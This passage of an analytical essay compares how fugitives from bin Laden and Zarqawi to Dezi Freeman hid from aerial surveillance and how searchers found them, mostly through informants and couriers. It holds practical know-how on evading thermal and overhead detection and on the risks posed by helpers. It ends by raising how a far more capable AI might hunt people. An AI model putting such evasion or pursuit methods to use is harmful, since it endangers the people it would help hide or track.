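The list is weaker evidence that the advice changed anyone's behavior. Before leaving Timbuktu, the fighters bought fifty grass mats, which officials believed were for screening their vehicles. That would fit one of the tips. But in Diabaly they moved their trucks under mango trees only after French aircraft had burned trucks left in the open. When the bombing began in Timbuktu, a repairman saw Abou Zeid hurriedly park under two tamarind trees and dive under a shop awning with his men. The repairman and his employees, who had not read the list, ran for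 cover too.

Bin Laden, who spent his last years indoors in Pakistan, also told the North African branch in a letter that planting trees would give its fighters cover from spy aircraft. Cedric Leighton, a retired Air Force colonel who had helped set up the Predator drone programme, told Callimachi that the fighters' methods were sensible but gained them only a little more time. For example, heat sensors on newer drones could sometimes detect a recently driven car.

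In September 2011, less than four months after the list appeared, a drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric from the same branch as the list's author. His death doesn't show that the advice was useless, since nobody outside the group knows whether he was following it or how many strikes it prevented.

### What hiding cost

When these groups hid from aircraft, they lost much of what they needed to fight, beginning with the ability to move. American air controllers noted in late February 2002 that the fighters near Shah-i-Kot knew someone was looking for them and were keeping still. On 5 March, during the battle, a Predator spotted vehicles and fighters in a ravine south of Ginger. Aircraft attacked them over several hours, and the controller on the ground reported 200 to 300 people hit in the open. Counts made during a battle are often too high, but this one was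 as large as the planners' estimate for the whole valley.

Staying off the radio also slowed communication. At three kilometres an hour, a fair pace for steep ground at that altitude, a runner would need more than two and a half hours to carry a message the length of the valley, about eight kilometres, and more than five to bring back a reply. A commander who depends on runners can hold a position he prepared in advance, but he can hardly respond to an attack already under way. Radio silence also slows learning, because a unit can't quickly warn others about what has just bombed it. The Taliban's poor communications in 2001 slowed learning in the same way, though nobody intended it.

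Dispersal made it harder to gather a force large enough to win anything, as soldiers in Ukraine have also found under far more numerous drones. Most accounts that Biddle used estimate that the Taliban and their foreign allies had 40,000 to 50,000 troops in the autumn of 2001. In March 2002 the force at Shah-i-Kot was perhaps 700 to 1,000, or about 2% of that. Defeat explains most of the drop, since the other fighters had died, surrendered, changed sides, gone home or fled abroad. But aircraft dropped more than 250 bombs a day on the few who still gathered in one place. According to *Operation Anaconda* (Kugler, Baranick and Binnendijk, 2009), the enemy then avoided pitched battles with American forces.

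Leaders fared better than their armies. *Air Power Against Terror*, a history of the air campaign, reports that American military action was thought to have killed only three of the top twenty al-Qaeda leaders believed to have been in Afghanistan when the war began. It also says that many fighters escaped from Tora Bora to Pakistan in December 2001. The caves there protected them from American bombs for a while, and they bribed the Afghan troops searching on the ground to let them through, reportedly paying as much as $5,000 a man.

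The later drone campaigns did similar damage to groups that were already small. A group that followed the Yemeni advice gave up telephones, open meetings and settled bases. The number of members killed understates this damage, because a group that obeys the advice may lose fewer people and still get much less done. Governing while hiding is especially hard. The fighters in Timbuktu had run a city, with a tax office for their commander, and lost it within weeks of the French intervention. In March 2013 France confirmed that Abou Zeid had died in fighting in the mountains of northern Mali.

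## Hiding indoors and among other people: Osama bin Laden and Dezi Freeman

Overhead search did not locate Osama bin Laden or Dezi Freeman. Bin Laden advised his North African followers to plant trees as cover from spy aircraft, but he hid mostly in houses. He spent nine years in Pakistan, nearly six of them in one compound in the city of Abbottabad. Freeman, an Australian who shot dead two police officers in August 2025, allegedly stayed with a series of hosts while hundreds of police searched the bush around his home.

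### What a roof hides

A roof blocks both light and the infrared from a body. Some heat escapes, but it is very little to detect a person by. If all 100 watts of a resting adult's heat escaped evenly through a 300-square-metre roof, the surface would warm by about 0.03 degrees, less than a third of the smallest difference that Vietnam War infrared scanners could detect. A boiling kettle gives off twenty times as much heat as a resting adult.

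Most people who hide indoors sometimes go outside, where a camera can easily detect them. But in a town the camera shows hundreds of people, and a hider who behaves like his neighbours gives the searcher no reason to single him out. As with the herdsmen of the Shah-i-Kot, the searcher detects the person but fails to recognise him.

Recognizing one person takes a lot of information. Pakistan had roughly 180 million people in 2010. Singling out one of them would take 27 or 28 yes-or-no questions, if each answer halved the number of candidates. An analyst might get three or four answers from an overhead picture of a man in a garden (he is an adult, he is male, he looks tall), which leaves more than ten million people. Sharper pictures provide more answers, but a satellite can't resolve a face.

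Someone who stays inside also needs helpers who can go out freely, so the helpers must be people nobody is looking for.

### Bin Laden's houses

The fullest public account of bin Laden's years in Pakistan is the report of the Abbottabad Commission, an inquiry that Pakistan's parliament set up after American forces killed him in 2011. The commission's four members, all retired senior officials, drew on 201 interviews, according to *Bin Laden's life on the run* (Bergen, 2013). The report stayed secret until Al Jazeera published a leaked copy in 2013.

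Bin Laden arrived in Pakistan in the spring or summer of 2002 and lived in at least six places there, according to a summary of the report carried by KASU, an American public radio station. The Christian Science Monitor's *Osama bin Laden's life in Pakistan* traces his moves from Peshawar and the tribal districts along the Afghan border to the Swat valley and, about a month later, to the town of Haripur. In 2005 he settled in Abbottabad with wives, children and grandchildren.

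Bin Laden took more risks in the early years. He travelled fairly often, without his beard. A traffic policeman once stopped his car for speeding, but his guard quickly settled the matter. After Pakistan arrested Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, in March 2003, bin Laden stopped meeting members of al-Qaeda in person, except for two brothers who served as his bodyguards and couriers. They lived in the Abbottabad compound with their families, and he paid them about $100 a month each.

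Many of the household's precautions were against neighbours and officials. The brothers made their phone calls from public booths in cities at least an hour's drive away. They installed four gas meters and four electricity meters so that no single bill would look too large for the number of people who officially lived there. When bin Laden's youngest wife gave birth in hospital, the staff were told she was deaf and mute, so they did not question her. A young daughter of one of the brothers recognised bin Laden on television as the tall man who lived in the compound, and her father then banned television.

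Bin Laden wore a cowboy hat outdoors and walked under grape arbours to hide from aircraft and satellites. The hat was probably unnecessary against satellites, but it could have helped hide him from a low drone or someone at an upstairs window. The arbours also hid how often he was outside.

The house stood out from its neighbours. It was unusually large, with barbed wire and an unauthorised third floor, and the residents burned their rubbish. Tankel (2013) explains in *Unpacking the Abbotabad Commission Report* why these oddities attracted so little attention. The couriers had bought the house with fake identity cards, which were common. They never paid property tax, but fewer than 10% of Pakistanis paid taxes, so this would have ruled out hardly anyone. Even a combination of oddities that fitted only one household in a thousand would have left more than 20,000 households to check.

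The authorities were not checking very hard, either. A local survey listed the house as uninhabited when at least 25 people lived there. Pakistan's main intelligence service lost interest in the hunt around 2005, when the United States stopped sending it information. The Commission blamed incompetence and negligence but could not rule out that some officials had helped bin Laden. American officials who studied the papers from the house said they had found no sign that Pakistan's leaders knew he was there. If any officials did help him, his case is weaker evidence that a man can hide among people from a state that is trying to find him.

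### From prisoners to a courier to a house

The trail to Abbottabad began with prisoners. From 2002 several of them mentioned a man they knew as Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed told his interrogators that al-Kuwaiti had retired. Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative whom Kurdish forces caught in northern Iraq in January 2004, described him as a close assistant who carried bin Laden's messages. Ghul also guessed, correctly, that bin Laden was living in a house in Pakistan with a family and few guards. Abu Faraj al-Libi, a senior al-Qaeda figure whom Pakistan arrested in 2005, denied knowing al-Kuwaiti. The CIA's analysts thought Mohammed and al-Libi were protecting someone important.

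People still dispute whether torture produced any of this information. The US Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2014 that Ghul gave his most useful information before the CIA used coercive methods on him, and that the agency already had reports about al-Kuwaiti from other sources. The CIA replied that prisoners it had interrogated with those methods also supplied important information. On either account, the clue was a personal tie that people remembered from before 2003, when bin Laden withdrew from his organisation and stopped meeting them.

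The CIA took until about 2007 to learn the courier's real name, Ibrahim Saeed Ahmed, and until 2010 to find him. Intercepted phone calls helped place him around Peshawar, and in August 2010 Pakistanis working for the CIA followed his car to the compound.

His care with telephones had kept the house hidden until then. If someone always drives for an hour at 60 kilometres an hour before making a call, locating the call shows only that he lives within a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres. The CIA found the address by following the car.

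### What satellites and drones added

Overhead search was useful once the CIA knew which house to watch. American satellites photographed the compound for more than eight months, and newspapers later reported that stealth drones had also flown over it. The pictures showed walls several metres high and helped the raiders plan. Analysts judged from the washing on the clothes lines that a third family, which hardly ever went out, lived there besides the two couriers' families.

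The pictures also showed a man who walked round the garden day after day and never left the compound. The analysts called him the Pacer. They tried to estimate his height from his shadow, but could only narrow it to between about 173 and 203 centimetres. Bin Laden, at about 193 centimetres, was within that range, but so were many other men.

When the sun is halfway up the sky, a person's shadow on level ground is as long as the person is tall. An uncertainty of seven or eight centimetres at each end of the shadow therefore makes the height uncertain by about 15 centimetres either way. A satellite with a mirror as wide as Hubble's can resolve detail no finer than about 13 centimetres, so a height uncertainty of that size is hard to avoid.

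The CIA also tried to get a sample of the family's DNA. It paid a Pakistani doctor, Shakeel Afridi, about $100,000 to run a vaccination programme in Abbottabad, hoping to compare blood from the children with DNA from bin Laden's relatives. About two weeks before the raid, Afridi arrived outside the compound and telephoned one of the couriers, who told him that nobody was home.

The analysts therefore went into the final meetings without an identification. Those most committed to the case put the probability that bin Laden was there as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put it at about 60%, and one member of a sceptical review team put it at 40%. Morell told President Barack Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist, had been stronger. Obama later said he had thought the odds were fifty-fifty.

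These estimates differed although everyone had much the same evidence. The evidence fitted bin Laden well, but the courier might also have found new work protecting another rich man with secrets. More months of pictures of a man under a vine would probably not have settled the question. On 2 May 2011, American commandos entered the house and killed bin Laden in a raid that lasted less than 40 minutes.

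### The search for Freeman

On 26 August 2025 police went to search the converted bus where Freeman, aged 56, lived with his family at Porepunkah, in the mountains of the Australian state of Victoria. They were investigating an alleged sexual assault on a child. Freeman killed two officers, wounded a third and ran into the bush, which he knew well. He belonged to the "sovereign citizen" movement, whose members deny that governments have authority over them.

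More than 400 police joined the search in the first days. The Australian military provided surveillance aircraft, and by late September officers had searched more than 40 square kilometres on foot and from the air, according to The Nightly's *Dezi Freeman*. The Nightly later reported that they also used heat sensors. Much of the search was in Mount Buffalo National Park, next to Porepunkah. Police offered a A$1 million reward, the largest for an arrest in the state's history.

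Careful searching on the ground was very slow. In early December, teams with drones and dogs trained to find bodies spent five days searching 0.886 square kilometres of thick bush, according to Victoria Police's *Search for wanted fugitive Desmond Freeman continues* (2025). The park covers about 310 square kilometres, so the same teams would have needed almost five years to search all of it. They found nothing, and neither did a search of the adjoining ground in February. SBS's *Police say Dezi Freeman could have died in bushland* reports that by then police did not believe he was still alive in the area, although they had not ruled out that he had escaped, alone or with help.

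Police now allege that Freeman had been in other people's homes for months. They arrested eight people in three states on 1 December 2026, according to The Queenslander's *Cross-border Freeman investigation leads arrests* (2026). The Queenslander's *Cop killer’s alleged associates set to face court* (2026) reports where Freeman stayed, according to court documents. No court has yet tested these allegations, but one of the accused told a magistrate that Freeman had stayed in a bus on his land and used his wi-fi.

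| Dates | Where Freeman was, according to the allegations | What police were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August to 5 October 2025 | Not stated | The largest searches around Porepunkah |
| 6 October to 21 November | With two people since arrested at Lucyvale, Victoria | A special taskforce took over the search |
| 22 November to 20 December | At a home in Stanley, Victoria | Five-day search of Mount Buffalo |
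| 21 December to 8 January 2026 | On a property at Greenwich Park, New South Wales | Taskforce inquiries |
| From 9 January, for an unknown time | At Wombeyan Caves, New South Wales | Second five-day search of Mount Buffalo, in February |

If the dates are right, the December and February searches had no chance of succeeding, because Freeman was not in the area.

The first 41 days are harder to judge. Freeman may have stayed in the bush while hundreds of people searched for him, in which case his escape owed a lot to the terrain and perhaps to his own skill. Or he may have left within hours, in which case the roadblocks failed and the bush mattered little. Police have not said publicly which they believe. They eventually found him at Thologolong, near the New South Wales border and about 150 kilometres from Porepunkah, and the allegations made public so far do not explain how he got there.

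Freeman hid in a shipping container on a rural property near a main road. The owner had been away in Tasmania for several months, and a cousin who kept cattle next door thought the place was empty, according to SBS's *The burning questions that remain after the shooting of Dezi Freeman*. Several containers stood on the property among tarpaulins and old equipment, so one with an awning and two chairs outside would hardly have looked suspicious from the air, even in a very good picture.

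### How police traced him

Police have said little about how they located Freeman. Asked on the day Freeman died whether someone had tipped off police, Mike Bush, the state's chief commissioner, credited "a very diligent, professional investigation" and said that any information about the reward would stay confidential. He said officers had been at the scene for more than 24 hours by then.

At a hearing before the state coroner in May 2026, a lawyer assisting the coroner said that police intelligence had placed Freeman at Thologolong a week before his death, according to *'Come have a beer'* by Sciberras, Meehan and Lock. *Two arrested as police probe Dezi Freeman's time on run*, by Wilson, Sciberras and Godde, reported that specialist officers then secretly watched the property for days. They moved in at 5:30 a.m. on 30 March. Freeman came out after several hours and raised a pistol he had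 taken from one of the dead officers, and police shot him.

Press reports give more detail about what came before, but with less certainty. Cove, in *Dezi Freeman call intercepted days after Porepunkah double police shooting*, drawing partly on Melbourne's Herald Sun, describes three leads. In the first days, police intercepted a call in which Freeman admitted to an associate that he had made a terrible mistake, but they could not locate him. Months later, they examined the movements of someone close to him and found that a car linked to that person had travelled several times between Porepunkah and Thologolong. Finally, a member of the public rang with a tip at about 5:30 a.m. on the last day.

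The third lead, a call at 5:30 a.m., cannot have brought police to the property, because they had been watching it for days and were already moving in. A tip may have come earlier, or the newspaper's sources may have confused two events. The car journeys fit the official dates better, although police have not confirmed the journeys.

The public had offered plenty of information. By 24 October detectives had investigated over 1,700 pieces of intelligence, and they said then that only help from the public would resolve the case, according to Victoria Police's *Taskforce Summit leads search for Desmond Freeman* (2025). By 5 December the figure had passed 1,950. The rate fell from about 29 a day in the first two months to six a day in the next six weeks, as the news grew old. Most of these reports must have been false leads, because one man could not have been in so many places.

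### Helpers as shelter and weakness

Detective Inspector Anthony Gasparini, of the taskforce, said after Freeman's death that police had thought from the outset that he would need significant support if he was alive. Victoria Police's *Seven warrants executed in Victoria and NSW* (2026), which quotes him, also gives the official view that several people helped Freeman as he moved between the two states. By the first anniversary of the shootings, Bush said of the helpers, "we know who they are" (Alpine Observer, 2026). Police can reconstruct a support network much more easily after finding the hider, because each address leads to the next.

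Helpers solved problems that had exposed other fugitives. Eric Rudolph and Tom Phillips both encountered police after going to shops at night, a trip bin Laden's helpers spared him. Freeman could use an internet connection in somebody else's name, so even a searcher who intercepted his messages might not have known they were his.

The price is that each helper can lead the searcher to the door. Suppose that every helper has a 5% chance each year of giving the hider away, whether by talking, by making a mistake or because someone follows him. If the risks are independent, the hider's chance of staying hidden is

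chance = 0.95^(helpers × years)

The chance of staying hidden for nine years is 40% with two helpers and less than 3% with eight. With eight helpers for only seven months, it is 79%. The 5% is invented, and real risks are not independent, because an arrested helper may name the others. But the formula shows why bin Laden cut his contacts so sharply, and why a network that works well for half a year may be very unlikely to last a decade.

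The risk for each helper also depends on whether the searcher knows he exists. The CIA heard of bin Laden's courier years before it could find him, but once it had found him, it only needed to follow him. American troops had similarly worked through Saddam Hussein's relatives and bodyguards to find him in 2003. Freeman's case is similar if the reports about the car are right.

The rewards did not obviously turn either man's helpers against him. The American government offered $25 million for bin Laden, and nobody is known to have collected it. If the charges against Freeman's alleged hosts are true, several of them passed up A$1 million and risked prison. People who hide such men often do so for reasons that a reward does not change, such as religion, politics or friendship.

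Helpers can also get tired, and having fewer of them puts more work on each. The two brothers in Abbottabad had been doing everything for years. Letters that the raiders took from the house show that by early 2011 the brothers were worn out and wanted bin Laden to find somebody else to protect him. He was looking for replacements when the Americans arrived.

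## How hidden people were found

The CIA found Osama bin Laden by following a helper who unknowingly led them to him. In other hunts, people deliberately informed on the hider because they disliked him, wanted a reward or were prisoners themselves. Aircraft sometimes played a large part, but usually after somebody had told their crews where to look.

### Che Guevara and Saddam Hussein

In 1967 Che Guevara, an Argentine who had helped lead the Cuban revolution, tried to start a communist uprising in the mountains of south-eastern Bolivia. According to *Hunting Che* (Runkle, 2014), the jungle hid his band from aerial searches, and the band did not rely on radios that anyone could intercept. But in March Bolivian police found hundreds of the band's documents in a parked jeep. The documents listed contacts in the cities, communists abroad who were willing to help, and several bank accounts, and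 they helped the authorities break up Guevara's support network.

Guevara's band was left among farmers who had met his speeches with silence. One farmer's tip led to an ambush in which soldiers captured a guerrilla known as Paco. Paco's answers under questioning persuaded Félix Rodríguez, a CIA agent advising the Bolivians, that the search should focus on the area around the town of Vallegrande. The army sent in a battalion that American special forces had just trained. On the morning of 8 October a farmer told soldiers at the La Higuera barracks that 17 men had crossed his potato field. Two companies trapped the band in a canyon that day and captured the wounded Guevara after a battle of three and a half hours. The Bolivians shot him the next day, despite American objections.

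Runkle sees the case as evidence that informants matter more than technology or troop numbers, since only sixteen Americans took part and none of them fought. He also warns against reading too much into it, because Guevara was careless. Guevara split his force unnecessarily, planned his supplies badly and crossed rivers without first posting guards on the far bank. A more careful band might have lasted longer among the same farmers.

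Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, disappeared when American troops took Baghdad in April 2003. A special forces unit called Task Force 121 first hunted and questioned senior officials of his government but got little useful information from them, according to an article in Small Wars Journal. Eric Maddox, an army interrogator, concluded that such men had turned to their tribes for protection. Major Brian Reed, who was working on a doctorate in sociology, helped draw a chart of Saddam's relatives, bodyguards and tribal connections. Most of these people had held no important office, so the earlier questioning had largely missed them.

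By the morning of 13 December the task force had caught Muhammad Ibrahim al-Muslit, whom it considered the key man in the network. After about four hours of interrogation he said that Saddam was at a farm in ad-Dawr, south of Tikrit. About 600 soldiers went there that night with special forces. According to the U.S. Army's *Operation RED DAWN nets Saddam Hussein*, they searched two farmhouses and did not find him. Two informants then revealed the exact spot, a covered hole in the ground, and Saddam put up his hands when the soldiers opened it. Searchers on the right farm had missed him, so an aerial picture would hardly have been enough to find him.

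Reed (2006), in *Formalizing the Informal*, attributed Saddam's capture to the web of family and tribal ties. He had taken part in the hunt, so he was partly judging his own work. Marks and colleagues stressed that the invasion had given the United States control of the whole country and that Saddam had waited too long to leave. Both explanations are probably right. The soldiers used the chart to identify whom to arrest, and they could arrest him because they occupied Iraq.

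The method worked faster in some places than in others. In February 2010, Slate's *Searching for Saddam* raised the question of why social network analysis had not led to bin Laden. Six months later, Pakistanis working for the CIA followed his courier home.

### Abu Musab al-Zarqawi and Danilo Cavalcante

American forces pursued Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, for three years. According to the Sun Journal, Iraqi forces reportedly captured him in 2005 but let him go because they did not recognise him. He was also said to have jumped from a moving truck and escaped special forces while a Predator drone filmed him.

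The successful lead came from a prisoner. Defense Media Network's *JSOC and the Hunt for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi* describes an interrogation report of 18 May 2006 that gave the Baghdad address of Zarqawi's spiritual adviser, Sheikh Abd al-Rahman. The prisoner said that Rahman visited Zarqawi every seven to ten days. Drones then watched Rahman's home around the clock, and on 7 June an operator saw his car heading north out of Baghdad. Rahman changed vehicles twice, but the Americans tracked him to a house near the town of Hibhib. A heavy-set man in black came out, checked the road and went back in. Lieutenant General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the hunt, identified him as Zarqawi, and an F-16 bombed the house. Zarqawi died of his wounds soon afterwards.

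If the prisoner was right about how often Rahman visited, Rahman should have made two or three visits in those twenty days. Either he had become more careful or the watchers missed some.

*Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008) reports more than 600 hours of surveillance before the strike on Zarqawi, while *The All-Seeing Air Force* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) estimates 300 hours of video. The larger figure covers all the surveillance of Zarqawi's network, so the two are not directly comparable. Watching a single house continuously from 18 May would have taken about 480 hours, so 300 hours of video implies that the watch either started later or had gaps.

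Flynn and his co-authors, all military officers, called airborne surveillance necessary but wrote that it "alone was not sufficient". A camera zoomed in on one man cannot search a city, so someone has to tell its operators where to look. They thought each source of intelligence filled gaps in the others. An intercepted signal may give a location without showing who is there. Video can follow a man without revealing his name, and an informer may know what the man intends but not exactly where he is.

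Officials credited different sources for the strike. The U.S. Air Force's *Coalition forces kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi* reported that General George Casey, who commanded the coalition, credited tips and intelligence from senior figures in Zarqawi's own network. The Christian Science Monitor's *A long trail to finding Zarqawi* reported that Iraq's prime minister credited local informants, while an American spokesman credited the tracking of Rahman. Interception also helped in the wider hunt. A book excerpt in the Washington Examiner describes how American agencies identified al-Qaeda members through their use of internet cafés and then followed them. These accounts can all be true, but each government and agency had a reason to emphasize its own contribution.

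Cavalcante escaped from a county prison in Pennsylvania on 31 August 2023, nine days after a court sentenced him to life for murder. Searchers on foot and in the air failed to catch him for eleven days. On the evening of 11 September, people saw him crouching near a tree line and, two hours later, running from a garage where he had stolen a rifle. Hundreds of officers cordoned off nearly ten square miles (26 square kilometres), according to WITF's *How they got him* (2023).

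During the search for Cavalcante, an escaped inmate, a burglar alarm went off at a house just after midnight on 13 September. Officers found nobody there, but the alarm brought search teams to the area, including a federal plane with a heat camera. The police had requested the plane only that evening, according to Corrections1. At about 1 a.m. the camera detected a warm spot and the plane began to track it, but a thunderstorm then forced the plane to leave. Pennsylvania State Police's *State Police Announce Capture of Escaped Chester County Inmate* says that officers on the ground held the area until the search resumed shortly after 8 a.m. They surrounded Cavalcante before he noticed them, and a dog stopped him as he crawled away through the undergrowth.

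In this case an airborne sensor did detect Cavalcante, but the small cordon and the officers on the ground made this much easier. An aircraft that sweeps 50 square kilometres an hour could cover the whole cordon in about half an hour, compared with eight hours for the 400 square kilometres of the earlier example. There were also fewer warm animals, and officers were close enough to check them. Without those officers, Cavalcante would have had seven hours to walk away during the storm.

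### Nine hunts side by side

The table sorts the endings by main cause, with contributing causes in brackets. "Associate" means the searcher captured someone from the hider's circle and learned something useful from him.

| Hider | Time hidden | Main cover | Surveillance used | What ended it | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che Guevara | 7 months after police found his papers | Jungle | Aircraft | A farmer reported 17 men in his field | Tip (associate, own error) |
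| Saddam Hussein | 8 months | A hole on a farm | Drones, aircraft and satellites over Iraq | A prisoner named the farm | Associate (tip) |
| Abu Musab al-Zarqawi | About 3 years | Houses among civilians | Drones, intercepts | Drones followed an adviser whom a prisoner had named | Associate (overhead detection, interception) |
| Osama bin Laden | Over 9 years | Houses in Pakistan | Satellites, intercepts | Agents followed a courier whom prisoners had described | Associate (interception) |
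| Yahya Sinwar | Just over 1 year | Tunnels | Drones, intercepts, ground radar | An infantry patrol ran into him | Chance |
| Eric Rudolph | Over 5 years | Forest | Helicopters, heat cameras | An officer saw him looking for food behind a shop | Own error (chance) |
| Tom Phillips | Almost 4 years | Forest | Drones, helicopters, hidden cameras | Police responded to a burglary | Own error |
| Dezi Freeman | 7 months | Allegedly other people's property | Aircraft, drones, heat sensors | Police intelligence, with few details made public | Unclear |
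| Danilo Cavalcante | 13 days | Woods and undergrowth | Aircraft with heat cameras | A plane detected his heat after a burglar alarm | Overhead detection (tip, own error) |

The capture of an associate comes first in three of the nine cases, and the hider's own error in two. Interception of communications comes first in none, although it contributed to two. It has ended hunts outside these nine cases, including the one for the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar, whom Colombian police located in December 1993 by tracing his telephone calls to his family.

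The sorting involves some judgement, particularly between error and chance. Rudolph was unlucky to meet a patrol, but he had to keep going into town for food, and each trip made an encounter more likely. If one trip a week carries a 1% risk of meeting an officer, a hider has only about a 7% chance of making all 260 trips in five years without meeting one.

A table of how hunts ended also leaves out people nobody found. Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban, died of illness in 2013, more than eleven years after the Americans began looking for him. The reward for him was $10 million. Izzat Ibrahim al-Douri, Saddam's deputy, was still free when his party announced his death in 2020, seventeen years after the invasion.

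### Runkle's campaigns and the 2005 thesis

Benjamin Runkle, a former American defence official, has made the broadest comparison of military manhunts, which he defines as campaigns for which the United States sent troops abroad to capture or kill one man. In 2011 he told Small Wars Journal that he had reviewed eleven. Polin counted eight in Runkle's book, six of them successful, but the chapter titles name nine hunted men. Three of the nine escaped: Pancho Villa in Mexico, Augusto Sandino in Nicaragua and Mohammed Farah Aideed in Somalia. Runkle also discusses Guevara and Escobar, who bring the total to eleven hunts and eight successes, although local forces caught or killed both men.

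Runkle concluded that the attitude of the local population matters more than the terrain. He argues that Villa and Aideed escaped because the Americans lacked good information from local people. Marks and colleagues report that General John Pershing entered Mexico in 1916 to hunt Villa with 4,800 men, later received about 12,000 more, and had to search 94,000 square miles. That is about one man for every 14 square kilometres, even thinner than the search for Rudolph. The expedition's most notable success came when Pershing's aide, George Patton, went out with ten men to buy supplies. He stopped at a ranch that belonged to one of Villa's generals and shot the general as he tried to escape.

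Runkle applies the same reasoning to bin Laden's escape from Tora Bora in 2001. A US Senate committee report and the journalist Peter Bergen blamed a shortage of American troops. Runkle thinks a larger force would have failed too, because bin Laden had spent years buying the loyalty of the local Pashtuns. There is no way to test this, but the reported bribes to Afghan troops there fit his view.

Runkle's general finding is plausible, though these cases can't test it well. Once an informer has come forward, it is easy to conclude that the population was on the searcher's side. A fair test would rate local attitudes before anyone knew how each hunt ended. Even if the eleven cases were a random sample of such hunts, eight successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 90%. They are not a random sample, since Runkle told his interviewer that these hunts first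 attracted him because they were "such great adventure stories".

Marks and colleagues wrote their 2005 thesis to give the American military a method for finding people. They interviewed police officers, private investigators, bounty hunters and intelligence analysts, drew on their own experience, and listed sixteen past hunts. They admitted that the lack of clear statistics hampered much of the research.

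Their model treats detection as the strength of the trace a fugitive leaves multiplied by the searcher's ability to pick up that kind of trace. If either is zero, the fugitive is not detected. The product resembles the chance of detection per look in Koopman's formula, but it applies to every kind of intelligence. Bin Laden left no telephone trace, but he left a human one because someone had to carry his messages.

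When the officers finished, in June 2005, five of the sixteen hunts had failed or were still going on. Villa had escaped Pershing, and bin Laden, Khadaffy Janjalani and the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić were still free. Within six years those four were dead or in custody, so a comparison made in 2005 would have overstated how often people escape for good.

The thesis explains how searchers found seven of the others. Other people gave away four of the seven, including Saddam. A brothel owner who hoped to avoid deportation betrayed the bank robber John Dillinger. The bomber Ted Kaczynski had gone unidentified for 18 years when his brother recognised his writing. Mir Amal Kasi, who shot five people outside CIA headquarters in 1993, hid among the Baluch of Pakistan and Afghanistan for four years, until the tribal leader protecting him fell out with him and sought the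 reward.

Habits and traces exposed the remaining three: Rudolph, the terrorist known as Carlos the Jackal, and Abimael Guzmán, who led Peru's Shining Path insurgency. After Carlos got drunk in Khartoum and waved a pistol at a shopkeeper, his bodyguard came to the city to look after him, and a CIA team found Carlos by watching the bodyguard's car. Police in Lima identified Guzmán's hiding place partly from empty tubes of cream for psoriasis, which he was known to have. In none of the seven accounts did an aircraft find the person, but most of the accounts are only a few lines long, and five of the hunts ended in the 1990s or earlier, before armed forces had many drones.

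### Whether people or machines find hiders

Runkle comes close to saying that people, rather than machines, find hiders. Polin reports that Runkle considered the effect of American technology on these hunts "peripheral" at best, and ASIS International's *Book Review* (2012) reports that he expected enemies to go low-tech to avoid surveillance.

But Zarqawi's case cannot be divided up that way, because the hunt depended on both interrogation and drones. Suppose interrogators have a 30% chance of learning which associate visits the hider, and drones have a 50% chance of following that associate to the right house. The hunt then succeeds 15% of the time, and never if either part is missing. Most of the hunts in the table combined sources like this, even when officials or journalists later credited only one source.

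Going low-tech also has drawbacks. Bin Laden and Sinwar both gave up telephones and relied on couriers, and one of bin Laden's couriers led the CIA to him. According to Israeli officials, military operations had also limited where Sinwar could move. Surveillance can therefore help catch someone without ever detecting him, by confining him and making him rely on people who may give him away. It is hard to say how much it contributed, because nobody knows how long bin Laden would have stayed hidden if he had felt free to use a telephone.

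Some of the official explanations are also open to doubt. Police may describe a tip as ordinary detective work to protect an informer, as they may have done in Freeman's case. An army may credit informers to make the remaining members of a network suspect one another, or to conceal that it intercepted their communications.

The sensors were also scarce for most of this period. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2008 that the United States had 76 Predators, enough to keep 25 continuous patrols over Iraq, Afghanistan and the surrounding region. Flynn and colleagues recommended three continuous patrols over a target during the last stages of a hunt. At that rate, the force could have watched about eight targets at once, so commanders needed informers and intercepts to choose them. A searcher with thousands of patrols would depend less on informers, but it would still have to recognise the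 target in the footage.

### The hunts that few people write about

Famous hunts are a poor guide to how long fugitives usually last. The U.S. Marshals, the federal agency that pursues wanted people, arrested more than 36,000 felons in 2004 and helped state and local police catch another 31,600, according to Marks and colleagues. In one week of April 2005, more than 3,000 officers from many agencies arrested nearly 10,500 people. Most of those cases were never the subject of a book or long newspaper article. The totals do not show the odds of being caught, because they leave out everyone who stayed free. Many of the people arrested were probably living at an address the police could easily find.

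Lists that someone drew up before the hunts began are better evidence, because they include both successes and failures.

- The American military published a list of the 55 most wanted members of Saddam's government in 2003. Marks and colleagues report that 44 of them, or 80%, were in custody or dead within about two years.
- The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had publicly indicted 84 living people by October 2002, and 25 of them, or 30%, were still free. Serbian police arrested the last fugitive, Goran Hadžić, in July 2011.
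- Mexico's security forces captured or killed the drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán and another 107 of the country's 122 most violent criminals in a campaign that began in 2006, according to an article by Nicholas Krohley for the Modern War Institute. That is nearly nine in ten.

These people had money, followers and sometimes the protection of officials, which makes the figures more impressive. But they were also well known, and many kept trying to run an organisation or a government. Some of those wanted by the tribunal hardly needed to hide, because politicians would not hand them over. The lists therefore cannot show how well an obscure person who only wants to survive could hide.

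To illustrate the selection effect, suppose that 1,000 people go into hiding. Of these, 950 are careless or unlucky in where they hide and have a 20% chance of being found each week, while the other 50 have a 1% chance. After a year, almost all of the 950 have been found, but about 30 of the 50 are still hidden. Anyone who studied only the people still hidden would conclude that 1% of hiders were found each week, even though the searchers found about 190 people in the first week.

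This matters less for the claim that some people would always escape, because that claim concerns the 50, not the average fugitive. For them, it matters more whether the weekly risk of being found stays the same. At 1% a week, the expected number still free after ten years is about 0.3. If the risk falls because searchers lose interest, some may stay free for life. Al-Douri outlasted the large American occupation force, which left Iraq in 2011. Loss of interest explains Mullah Omar's case less well, since American troops were still in Afghanistan when he died. Accounts differ on whether he spent those years there or in Pakistan, where the troops could not freely search.

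## Which limits of past searchers a far more capable AI would share

Izzat Ibrahim al-Douri was still free when the US army left Iraq. An AI might never stop searching, but past searchers had weaknesses besides losing interest, and how many of those a far more capable AI would share depends on what it controls.

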